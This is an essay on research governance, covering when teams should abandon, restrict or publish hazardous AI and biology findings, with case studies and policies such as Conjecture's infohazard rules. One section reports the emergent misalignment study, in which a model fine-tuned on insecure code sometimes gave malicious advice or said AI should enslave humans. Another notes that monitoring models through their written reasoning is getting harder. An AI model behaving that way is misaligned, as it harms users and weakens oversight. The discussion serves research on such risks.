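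Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is useful and hard to give up.

Detection helps less than one might hope. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover that writes fake news, partly to develop defences against such models. When the team filtered Grover's articles through a detector, the ones that got past it were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Even a reliable detector of fake voices might be impractical, because somebody would have to monitor telephone calls and deal with the ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake.

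Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. They leave out the other benefits of openness, so this conclusion alone isn't enough reason for a team to withhold its results. Some problems with AI systems are also much like software flaws. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, although nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

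Shevlane and Dafoe's framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, but they suggest it could also cover careless use. For research that advances AI capabilities, AI developers would then replace attackers in the framework. The leading companies could probably find many such results themselves, so a safety team's paper might most help the companies just behind them. No defender can patch a capability advance, so the main benefit of abstaining is to delay it.

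### The unilateralist's curse

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same work, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each of ten teams could justify publishing because one of the other nine might, and their decisions would bring about the outcome they predicted.

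This is good advice when the other teams are colleagues who might follow the same rule. It is less convincing when a rival will publish next month regardless, because ignoring that rival does not lengthen the delay.

The problem remains even if all ten teams are careful. Suppose the research would do more harm than good, and each team has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty teams, that chance would be about 88%. To bring the risk for ten teams down to 10%, each team would have to cut its chance of error to about 1%.

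The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic actor decides the outcome, so harmful acts happen too often. The risk is lower if the teams tend to make the same mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed risk assessment, they might all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance that any of them goes ahead would stay at 10%.

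A team that knows these numbers might use them as an excuse to go ahead, since even if it abstains, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will not. But if the team knows that the other nine have considered the project and turned it down, it should suspect that it is the one making the mistake.

Consulting others can alert a team to a danger it missed, but it also spreads the idea, and a team cannot consult rivals it doesn't know about. A team can also defer to the group's judgement even when it disagrees. If the ten teams voted and went ahead only with a majority, at least six would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about 0.015% if their errors are independent. This works only if the outvoted teams respect the result and all the teams say what they think, since nine teams that have not done a project may never have thought of it.

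The teams could instead agree on a rule in advance, such as not starting a certain kind of work without outside review. They would then not have to discuss each dangerous idea with everyone, but the rule would bind only those who join. If seven teams follow the rule and three stay outside, there is still a 27% chance that one of the three goes ahead. A rule can also be too strict. If any one of ten teams could veto a project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they would block 65% of good projects.

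### When the argument is a good reason

"Someone else will do it" is a good reason to start when the team has evidence of a rival and a plan for using its lead. The evidence might be a published paper one step short of the result, or a new tool that has led several groups to work on the same problem. The plan might be to build a fix that takes longer to build than the rival is likely to take to reach the result. The team must also be able to keep the result secret in the meantime, and it should be content for other teams in its position to make the same choice.

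The argument that someone else will find it anyway is an excuse when the rival is hypothetical, or is a colleague who would hold back if asked. It is also an excuse when the result is a capability advance and the team has no use for its lead except to publish first. A team can check its motives by imagining that the rival publishes next month and gets all the credit. If the team cares only about safety and has no defence to build, this should trouble it no more than if it had published the result itself.

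AI companies certainly want their chatbots to be better at mathematics, so the professor on the imagined team with the guessing detector might have argued in January that they would find any improvement anyway. But the professor would also have needed some reason to think that companies were about to try feeding a guessing signal back into training, and even the team had not thought of that yet.

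## Why do dangerous implications often become clear only later?

In January, the professor on the imagined team could not weigh the danger of a finding that nobody would make until April. Kosoy conceded that the implications of research sometimes become clear only later. How much this weakens her advice not to start depends on the reason for the delay. Sometimes nobody could have known the implications without running the experiment. At other times the facts were available but nobody had considered what they implied, so an hour of thought at the start might have revealed the danger.

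People often use the phrase "unintended consequences" both for effects that nobody foresaw and for effects that people foresaw, or could have foreseen, but did not want. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) traces the vocabulary to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated consequences", which nobody had foreseen. Most researchers now say "unintended" instead. The paper cites two critics, Parvin and Pollock, who worry that the newer phrase lets people disown consequences they could easily have predicted.

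### An unexpected result

In 1988 the Australian virologist Ron Jackson began looking for a virus that would make rabbits infertile. He switched to mice for a first test because the rabbit genes he needed were hard to get. When the work showed early promise, he realised that the method might also help to control mice, since a mouse plague cost Australian grain growers about $75 million every four years or so. Jackson worked with mousepox, a virus that cannot harm people but is closely related to the smallpox virus. By January 1998 he and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw had sterilised 70% of the females they treated in one strain of mice, but the method did not work in two others.

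They altered the virus again and tested it on ten mice of a strain that normally survives even the most lethal known mousepox. By the end of the month all ten were dead, according to The Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002). Jackson and his colleagues immediately saw what this might mean for smallpox, since vaccination would be the main defence if anyone released it. They then tried the virus on vaccinated mice, and by November they knew that it killed 60% of them. *Dual-use decision making* instead reports that all the vaccinated mice and 60% of the resistant ones died.

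The deaths surprised the researchers, although their proposal had mentioned a lethal virus as a possible outcome, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. They called it unlikely because earlier test mice had been resistant. Institutional and government committees reviewed the proposal, and Jackson recalls that neither raised any issue beyond routine precautions for containing the virus. He also says that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. The colleagues who later called the outcome predictable therefore had some grounds.

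Nobody involved seems to have asked what someone who wanted to make a human disease worse could learn from a lethal result. Yet in 1997 the biophysicist Steven Block had already led a study for JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on security. The study examined how advances in molecular biology might produce more dangerous pathogens. Some critics dismissed it as futuristic, and Block told The Atlantic Monthly that he was relieved when the mousepox work supplied a real example. His forecast was right in general terms, but a team in Canberra could not have used it to work out which of its own experiments to avoid.

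A review system that sorts projects by the danger of the organism would probably have missed this one too, since mousepox does not infect people. Physiology News describes a proposal by a researcher named Dando for ethical review with four levels of regulation. Three depend on how dangerous the techniques or pathogens are. The fourth is for odd and unexpected findings, with the mousepox virus as the example, so reviewers can use it only after the finding has been made.

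Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the results, and the paper appeared in February 2001. Lewis and colleagues say the Australian government considered publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the outcome could be. The paper made the danger easier for other scientists to foresee, but it also alerted the wider public. Ramshaw had mentioned the work to *New Scientist* during an interview on another topic, and the magazine timed an article to coincide with the paper. The Federation of American Scientists describes tremendous media attention, including accusations that the research gave terrorists a roadmap.

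### A useful tool run in reverse

The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses machine learning to look for new drugs. Its software proposes molecules and predicts whether they would be toxic, so that chemists can avoid the toxic ones. When the organisers of a Swiss security conference asked the company to speak about misuse, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues tried setting the software to look for toxic molecules.

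Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that a drug discovery AI was generating designs for deadly molecules in under six hours. Urbina and colleagues counted 40,000 candidates, a figure that Suuberg (2022) also quotes in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the scientists withheld the operational details.

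Jackson and Ramshaw needed a surprising result to see the danger, but the company could have seen it as soon as its software worked. Software that can recognise toxic molecules in order to avoid them can also search for them, as anyone at the company could have realised by asking what it would do with the opposite goal. Urbina and colleagues admitted in their paper that the thought had not struck them before the invitation. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the work a "wake-up call" for companies using similar technology. Urbina's team briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

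Some doubted that the demonstration revealed much danger. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an unreasonable spectre and remarked that the world already has enough of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* accepts that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but notes that it did not show that the new molecules would be toxic. A list of predictions is also far from a weapon, because someone still has to make the substance.

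Asking about the opposite goal takes minutes, so every team could do it. But the answer would be worrying for many harmless projects. A spam filter can help a spammer write messages that get through. Someone could use the imagined team's detector to train a chatbot to sound confident when it is guessing. The question helps a team find a danger, but the team still has to judge how serious the danger is and how much the tool would add to what people can already do.

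### Results that need scale or company

Some results are harmless until someone combines them with other results or applies them with far more computing power. A commenter on Kosoy's post mentioned the long gap between the earliest papers on neural networks and the development of backpropagation. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting many simple connections, and backpropagation is now the standard way to work out those adjustments. To judge the danger of the early papers, a reader would have had to imagine both the missing method and computers that did not exist yet.

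OpenAI's researchers did not know at first which of their projects would matter most. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that around 2017 several projects convinced OpenAI that more computing power would keep improving its systems. The projects included work on robotics, systems that learn by playing against themselves, and networks that model language. He calls the language project the most notable "in retrospect" because it was a precursor of the GPT models.

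Pachocki also describes a moment when the implications suddenly became clear. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results, which made the researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI released more than a year later. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people within their lifetimes.

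Pachocki was writing three years after that night, by which time reasoning models had succeeded, and people tend to remember the premonitions that came true. The researchers must have suspected something beforehand, or they would not have been running the project. But his account makes it plausible that their suspicion became an expectation only when they saw results. He says that OpenAI's large training runs are still experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as the systems improve. If the people who build a model struggle to tell how capable it is, a funder who reads a proposal years earlier has little chance of predicting it.

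Benefits can become clear late too. While developing reasoning models, OpenAI's researchers realised that people might supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. This became one of the company's main tools for overseeing its systems, though Pachocki now says the company can rely on it less and less. A team that had refused to develop reasoning models because of dangers it could not yet specify would also have given up this method.

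### A side finding

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. They then found that when they asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time, while the original model did not. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

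The effect depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions. When the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class, the model did not become hostile in this way.

Betley and colleagues had not expected this, and they checked whether other researchers would have. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking before publication gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people would say they had expected the results.

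Publishing the finding of emergent misalignment seems to have been the right decision, even though a reviewer might have been alarmed by it as a possible information hazard. It showed that a narrow change in training can make a model behave badly in general. Developers who do not know this might produce such a model by accident, while anyone who wants a harmful model and can train one has more direct ways to get it. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a small amount of further training on good examples could largely reverse the effect.

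### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all four cases. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a town with ten cars can easily restrict them, but nobody there has seen a traffic jam. By the time the town has a hundred thousand cars, everyone knows the problems, but people's jobs and homes depend on driving.

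A research team faces a smaller version of this. Jackson had been working on his project for about ten years when the ten mice died. By mid-2023 OpenAI had spent several years acquiring computing power and organising its research around a few methods that improved with scale. Either project would have been much easier to abandon at the beginning, but the people involved would have had much less reason to.

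Collingridge wanted decision makers to prefer options they could easily correct once they learned more, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A research team could follow this advice by working in small steps, checking the implications after each one, and telling few people about early results. This works less well for knowledge than for machinery, because a team cannot make people forget what they heard at a seminar.

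The dilemma also makes early ignorance sound harder to avoid than it sometimes is. The drug company could have learned about its software's dangerous use years earlier with almost no effort. Jackson's reviewers had documents that mentioned the possibility of a lethal virus. Only the reasoning models and emergent misalignment fit Collingridge's description closely, because experts could not tell what the work implied until they saw results.

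### False alarms

Researchers also make the opposite mistake of seeing danger in results that turn out to be fairly harmless. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* reported that the company feared people would use it to produce huge volumes of misleading news. To show what misuse might look like, OpenAI had adapted the model to write endless positive or negative product reviews. Jack Clark, then the company's head of policy, said that developers who cannot anticipate all of a model's abilities have to test it to discover them. He added that many people outside OpenAI were better than the company at thinking of malicious uses.

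OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and the full model in November 2019, nine months after the announcement. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model did not produce a flood of fake news.

GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but it is hard to be sure because people who misuse a text generator have no reason to report it. Some of them may also have lost interest during the nine months before the full release. OpenAI may also have foreseen a real danger that only later models pose, since they write far more convincingly. In any case, the delay did little harm, because outsiders got the full model less than a year late and could study the smaller versions in the meantime. If the same fear had kept OpenAI from starting the project, it would have lost all the research that it built on GPT-2, including the useful parts.

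An earlier false alarm concerned pure theory. One of the best-known results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the foundations of AI alignment, is logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result was not dangerous before releasing it. She noted that logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose, which she called an even more extreme example.

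The worry had some basis. MIRI expected AI systems to need some way of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, so a better theory might have helped someone build a more powerful system. In 2018, two years after releasing the result, MIRI described it as an interesting hint about how such reasoning could work, which is far short of a capability advance. Companies meanwhile improved their systems mainly by training larger neural networks with more computing power. Because MIRI published the result after checking it, the false alarm only took up some staff time and delayed the release.

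We know these two alarms were false because the researchers eventually released their work and others could see what happened. When a team abandons a harmless project out of caution, no one finds out that it was harmless. The known cases will therefore include many dangers that people missed and relatively few that they imagined, whatever the true proportions are.

False alarms may well be more common than missed hazards, because most research is harmless. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 projects would produce a hazardous result, and a good reviewer recognises 80% of those at the start but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would flag 16 hazardous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about 86% of the warnings would be false alarms, and would miss 4 hazardous projects.

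The value of such a reviewer depends on how teams respond to its warnings. If they drop every flagged project, they lose 98 harmless ones to avoid 16 hazardous ones, which makes sense only if the hazardous ones are very harmful. If they respond with a second look, a smaller first experiment or a slower release, most harmless projects can still go ahead. False alarms are then only an inconvenience, so the reviewer can flag projects on weaker evidence.

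### What studies show about foresight

Researchers seldom look for dangerous consequences unless they are required to. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities who had built systems as part of their research. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related fields. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but doing so was not part of their usual work. They had no formal process for it, and academic life rewarded fast progress and publication.

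Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is across the field. But people who agree to discuss the side effects of their research probably care about them more than most, so the study may well understate the neglect. Design researchers have produced tools to help, such as card decks that prompt people to imagine how a product might affect society. Do and colleagues note that others have often assumed these methods work, and that their effectiveness may be hard to evaluate. Many are also meant for designers and practitioners, not researchers.

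In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers in effect opted out. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had an incentive to play down negative effects.

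The rules also made it easy to opt out for the papers that would concern Kosoy most. NeurIPS told authors that they could do so if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. Authors opted out for about a quarter of papers on theory and on optimisation, compared with 2% of papers on applications. But optimisation, the study of how to find the best settings for a system, includes work on training models faster. A method that halves the cost of training falls under the exemption for general work because it helps with nearly every application.

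Researchers who did write about harm tended to choose familiar subjects. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of the statements and found themes such as bias, privacy, labour and the environment. These are real concerns, and a researcher can write about them without discovering anything new. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It covered deliberate misuse, bias and energy use, but had no separate part on whether the paper would encourage other companies to build more powerful models.

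NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and now uses a checklist on which authors report whether they discussed possible negative effects. Neither requirement applies until the work is finished. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended that researchers assess a project's impact before it starts and publish the results they expect, including the social effects. This would also give others a dated forecast to check.

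Stanford University required researchers to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive money from an AI grant programme (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 2021). Applicants wrote down the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel of academics from several fields discussed these with them. In a small survey after the first year, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. This suggests that early questions can change what researchers do, but it does not show that the researchers or the panel identified the right risks.

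None of these studies compared researchers' predictions with the harm that later occurred. Such a comparison would be difficult because people can rarely trace a harm to one paper, and nobody can observe a harm that a warning prevented. But Ashurst and colleagues released their dataset, which includes statements written in 2020 for nearly 1,900 papers, so someone could at least check how many of the better-known papers led to a problem that their authors had not mentioned. For now, the survey about emergent misalignment is closer to a test of foresight, although it measured whether researchers expected an experimental result, not whether they could predict misuse.

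### Grading a result as it develops

If teams can foresee this little, they need a way to judge results after getting them. They could use the three-part scale that a commenter proposed under Kosoy's post. The table applies it to OpenAI's reasoning models, which are a good example because Pachocki's essay describes what changed in mid-2023. The grades are rough, and another reader of the essay might choose different ones.

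| Question | Possible grades, from least to most worrying | Before the first results | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of what is missing does it supply? | Clearly not enough; might be enough; plausibly all of it | Clearly not enough | Might be enough |
| How concrete is it? | Abstract idea; impractical method; practical method | Abstract idea or impractical method | Nearly a practical method |
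| How original is it? | Combines ideas in the field; improves on one; applies one from outside; comes out of the blue | Improves on an idea in the field | Improves on an idea in the field |

The first two grades rise because the experiment worked. The third, for originality, stays the same because language models and training by reward were well known in 2023. A low grade for originality should reassure a team only a little. Other companies could have reached the same result by themselves, but a well-known idea can still have large effects once someone shows that it works at scale.

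The commenter who proposed the scale acknowledged that a new result might change the list of what very powerful AI still lacks, and therefore change the grades. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Before the results came in, the researchers did not know whether they could train models to reason at length on a large scale. Afterwards, they expected to do it. If OpenAI had graded the project only when it began, the grade would have been out of date by the night Pachocki and his colleague spent at the office.

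## What should a team do when the danger appears midway?

A team that discovers a danger partway through a project cannot undo the discovery, but it can still decide how much more to find out, whom to tell, and what to publish. The imagined team with the guessing detector reached this point in April, when the doctoral student found that her experiment made the chatbot much better at mathematics. Only the four team members knew then, and they had only a first result.

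### The choices that remain

The team could have done any of six things, or several of them one after another.

| Choice | What it can save | What it can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The remaining money, and the harm from anything further the team would have found | The members know what they found |
| Narrow the question | The useful part of the project | The finding still exists, and a member may return to it |
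| Continue under restriction | Most of what the team itself could learn | Every new result adds to what could leak |
| Tell people who can build a defence | Time to prepare before others find out | The team no longer controls who knows |
| Publish in part | Some credit, some outside checking and perhaps a warning | Readers may work out the rest |
| Publish in full | All the usual benefits of openness | The team can never withdraw the result |

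Stopping limits what the team learns more than any other option, but it may leave the team unsure whether there was any danger. For example, the better mathematics scores might have come from a marking mistake. A team that stops without telling anyone also gives no warning to the next group that tries the same thing.

Narrowing the question works when the dangerous part of a project is separate from the useful part. The detector team could have dropped the training experiment and carried on studying whether the detector recognises guesses. But a team whose whole aim is to make training cheaper can't narrow its project this way if cheaper training is the danger.

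To continue under restriction, the team would have had to keep the finding among its four members, move the code to a place that only they could open, and cancel the June seminar. The colleague who left in August would still have taken the finding to an AI company, so the restriction would have worked better if the team had imposed it before he learned of the finding.

Telling defenders would not have helped in this case, because better mathematics does not need a countermeasure and the companies that run chatbots would have used the method. If the student had instead found a way to make chatbots hide their guesses, the companies could have started working on a defence.

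A team that publishes only part of its work has to choose between leaving out the finding and leaving out the method. The detector team could have published its work on detection without mentioning training, which would have given readers few clues about the finding. Reporting the improvement without the method would still have created an idea hazard.

A team can restart a stopped project or publish a restricted result later, but it cannot undo publication. A team that is unsure should therefore restrict the work first and decide later whether to publish, unless defenders need the warning at once.

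### The bird flu papers

The dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 shows what happens when nobody makes these choices until the work is finished. The virus, H5N1, had caused fewer than 600 confirmed human infections by the end of 2011, but more than half were fatal. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison investigated with money from the US National Institutes of Health, and each found that an altered virus could spread between mammals.

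In the summer of 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both manuscripts. By then the government had paid for the experiments, the laboratories had finished them, and Fouchier had described his main result at the conference in Malta.

The board could only advise, and only the text was left to advise on. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The US health department passed this on to the authors and the journals.

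Redaction proved hard because public health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating hoped to use the missing details to recognise worrying changes in the viruses they collected. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them. No such system existed. To build one, officials would have had to decide who counted as a responsible scientist in dozens of countries and find a way to stop those people from passing the details on.

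US export controls exempt openly published research, so sending withheld details of the flu research abroad might have required a licence. Freedom-of-information law might also have forced an agency holding the full papers to release them. Withholding the details was also diplomatically difficult, because flu researchers depend on countries to share virus samples, and some of those countries already suspected that they would see little of the benefit.

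In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, many of them flu specialists, to Geneva. They concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm and might help with surveillance. Fouchier's revision also made clear that his virus was less deadly than early reports had suggested. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured this outcome.

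Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest and received in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board probably reversed itself both because it had better information and because partial publication had turned out to be impractical. Once redaction was ruled out, members who would have preferred it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. No known outbreak has come from the papers, which is reassuring but does not show that the risk was small.

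When the laboratories applied for their grants, the funder could have asked who would receive the methods if the experiments succeeded, and whether any system existed for sending them. No such system existed, so the funder could have built one, changed the project or turned it down before there were any manuscripts to argue about.

### Conjecture's labels

Two years after asking for a shared policy on dangerous results, Kosoy gave feedback on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Conjecture is a for-profit alignment company founded in London in late 2021. Its leaders were certain that some employees would work on hazardous projects during their alignment research.

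Conjecture's policy covers only information that could advance AI capabilities, not information that is merely embarrassing. Its examples include code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture uses a published technique for this purpose, or is even interested in one, since revealing this could draw attention to the technique.

At the beginning of a project, its leader meets the coordinator, a named person with access to every restricted project, to choose a disclosure level. At Conjecture, the coordinator was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. The two first discuss what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, and who knows about it or should. They then choose one of three levels. Staff may discuss a secret project only with specific people, a private project only with certain groups, such as everyone at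 Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, and a public project with anyone.

Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret. The coordinator normally agrees and has to justify a refusal. Conjecture also wanted new technical or conceptual projects to start as secret if they could conceivably advance capabilities. This default is useful because secrecy is easiest to arrange when only two or three people know about the project.

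Every secret or private project has an access document. For a secret project, it lists everyone who knows about the project and any information the group has agreed to share more widely. Anyone on the project can propose a new member, but the others can object and the coordinator makes the final decision. When a private project becomes secret, people who know about it but no longer work on it stay on a separate list. Conjecture recognised that these documents were a minor security risk, since a thief could use one to learn whom to approach.

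If an employee on a public project thinks of an experiment that might advance capabilities, Conjecture advises her to talk privately to the project's leader or the coordinator, who can spin the experiment off into a secret project to find out how hazardous it is. The team can make the experiment public if it proves safe, but a hazardous one stays secret while the original project remains public. The whole project becomes secret only if the experiment is dangerous enough. If the employee thinks her idea would help alignment and is very unlikely to advance capabilities, she can discuss it normally.

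Spinning off an experiment lets a team continue without either publishing or abandoning everything. This would have suited the detector team in April, because the student's training experiment was easy to separate from the rest. Spinning off works only if the employee notices the danger before running the experiment or soon afterwards. If she had already described the idea at a public seminar, a secret project could have protected only what came later.

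Moving a whole project from public to secret is a last resort. Conjecture told staff to assume that anything they had shared publicly was permanently out, and trying to hide it could draw attention to it. Anyone who proposes such a change therefore has to convince the coordinator. Making a private project public requires approval from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.

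Conjecture said it would fire anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, but would be more lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly. Someone who lets something slip in conversation should tell the project's leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it, because immediately asking them to keep it secret might only show them that it mattered. The company also expected secrecy to be lonely, especially for young employees whose friends were mostly colleagues. It considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, because an isolated person is more likely to talk.

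The policy controls who knows about a project, but nothing in it forbids anyone to start one. Conjecture wanted its coordinator to keep track of what the company was deliberately not working on, so its leaders evidently expected to turn some projects down, though they published no criteria for doing so. A project that Kosoy would advise against could go ahead under the policy as long as it was kept secret.

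### Whether Conjecture kept to its policy

The company at first highlighted the policy as an accomplishment in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on its first eight months of work (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). It was still using the policy in 2023, when it withheld details of a new research programme on AI systems that reason in human-like ways, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The critique's two anonymous authors wanted the company to show the details to at least a few trusted researchers.

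The same authors pointed out that Leahy, or a majority of the company's owners, could overturn the policy. They also worried that only Leahy could see every project. Other employees might not know that some projects existed, so they could not judge whether the company's work as a whole was making AI more dangerous. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and said it contained inaccuracies, but the concern about Leahy's access follows from the policy itself and would apply to anyone in his position.

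Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. The original policy named him as coordinator and three colleagues as successors. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the copy on the company's website, lists the successors by job title, so a new chief executive could have taken over as coordinator. It is not publicly known whether one did.

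Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and to write better guidance after using it for some months. It does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many projects it kept secret, how often the coordinator refused a request, or whether anything leaked. The policy was still in use a year after it began. Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would follow its example. It said many supported the policy in private, but none had publicly committed to a similar one by the time of the critique.

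### A committee with a public log

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that gives outsiders much more to inspect. The procedure is part of a code of conduct for safety research, which normally requires researchers to release their code, data and other materials. Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, worried that researchers could use an exception for information hazards as an excuse to withhold inconvenient evidence.

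A team that wants to withhold something has to convene a committee. It must include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. At a company, the internal safety team can take the expert's place if the knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still requires a named external reviewer on the committee. Claims that would justify a model release or a government decision go to a standing body that keeps minutes, much like the ethics boards that review medical research.

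The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce it
- which disclosure level applies
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The available levels are, in order, full release, redaction, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release.

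A public log then lists the level, the re-evaluation date, the kinds of material withheld, and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its re-evaluation date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

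At Conjecture, the coordinator has to justify refusing a request for secrecy, whereas under Navaie's procedure the team has to justify the secrecy. They also disagree about whether outsiders should know that a secret exists. Conjecture allowed employees to admit, when asked, that it had secret projects, but preferred them to avoid the subject. Navaie thinks that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale allows the restriction to be audited without defeating its purpose.

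A log entry probably reveals little about a data hazard. If it shows that a team has withheld a set of attack prompts, readers learn little, because everyone knows that such prompts exist. It is much less clear that an entry is safe for an idea hazard. If a small team that studies training methods logs a restriction on "training code" in May, its competitors can guess that it has found something and roughly what it is. Vaguer categories would help, but they would also give an appellant less to challenge.

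Nobody seems to have adopted the procedure. Navaie describes the whole code as a well-specified proposal and "not a validated intervention", and leaves a trial with a laboratory, funder or publication venue to future work. In his small test, two people scored three papers against the code's principles and largely agreed, but no committee decided whether to withhold anything. He also expects a laboratory that adopts the code alone to be at a disadvantage, because it would take on burdens that its competitors avoid.

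The lead researcher's seat on the committee is a weakness when the danger appears midway. That person knows the work best but also has the most to lose from a restriction. More importantly, the committee decides only what to withhold, not whether the team continues the experiments.

### Stopping conditions written in advance

A team can decide, before it has any results, what kind of result would make it stop. In many clinical trials, the investigators write such rules before the first patient enrolls. An independent committee then reviews the results at set points and can recommend ending the trial early based on those rules.

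Suppose five researchers have a year to test a training method they hope will make language models follow instructions more reliably. Before they start, they agree to hold checkpoints in months two, four and eight, and before any training run more than ten times larger than the last. At each checkpoint, they will give the model general tests unrelated to following instructions and work out how much less computing the new method needs than the usual one to reach the same score. They also write down how they will respond to the result.

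| Saving in computing | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | Carries on |
| 10% to 40% | Pauses larger runs, tells nobody new, and calls an outside reviewer within a week |
| More than 40% | Stops, unless the reviewer agrees in writing that it may continue |

The saving rises unexpectedly from 3% in month two to 30% in month four. The team pauses and calls the reviewer, a researcher from another department who agreed to the job at the start and will not be an author on any paper. She allows two team members to spend two weeks checking the result on small models. They repeat the training, use a different set of tests, and still find a saving of 28%.

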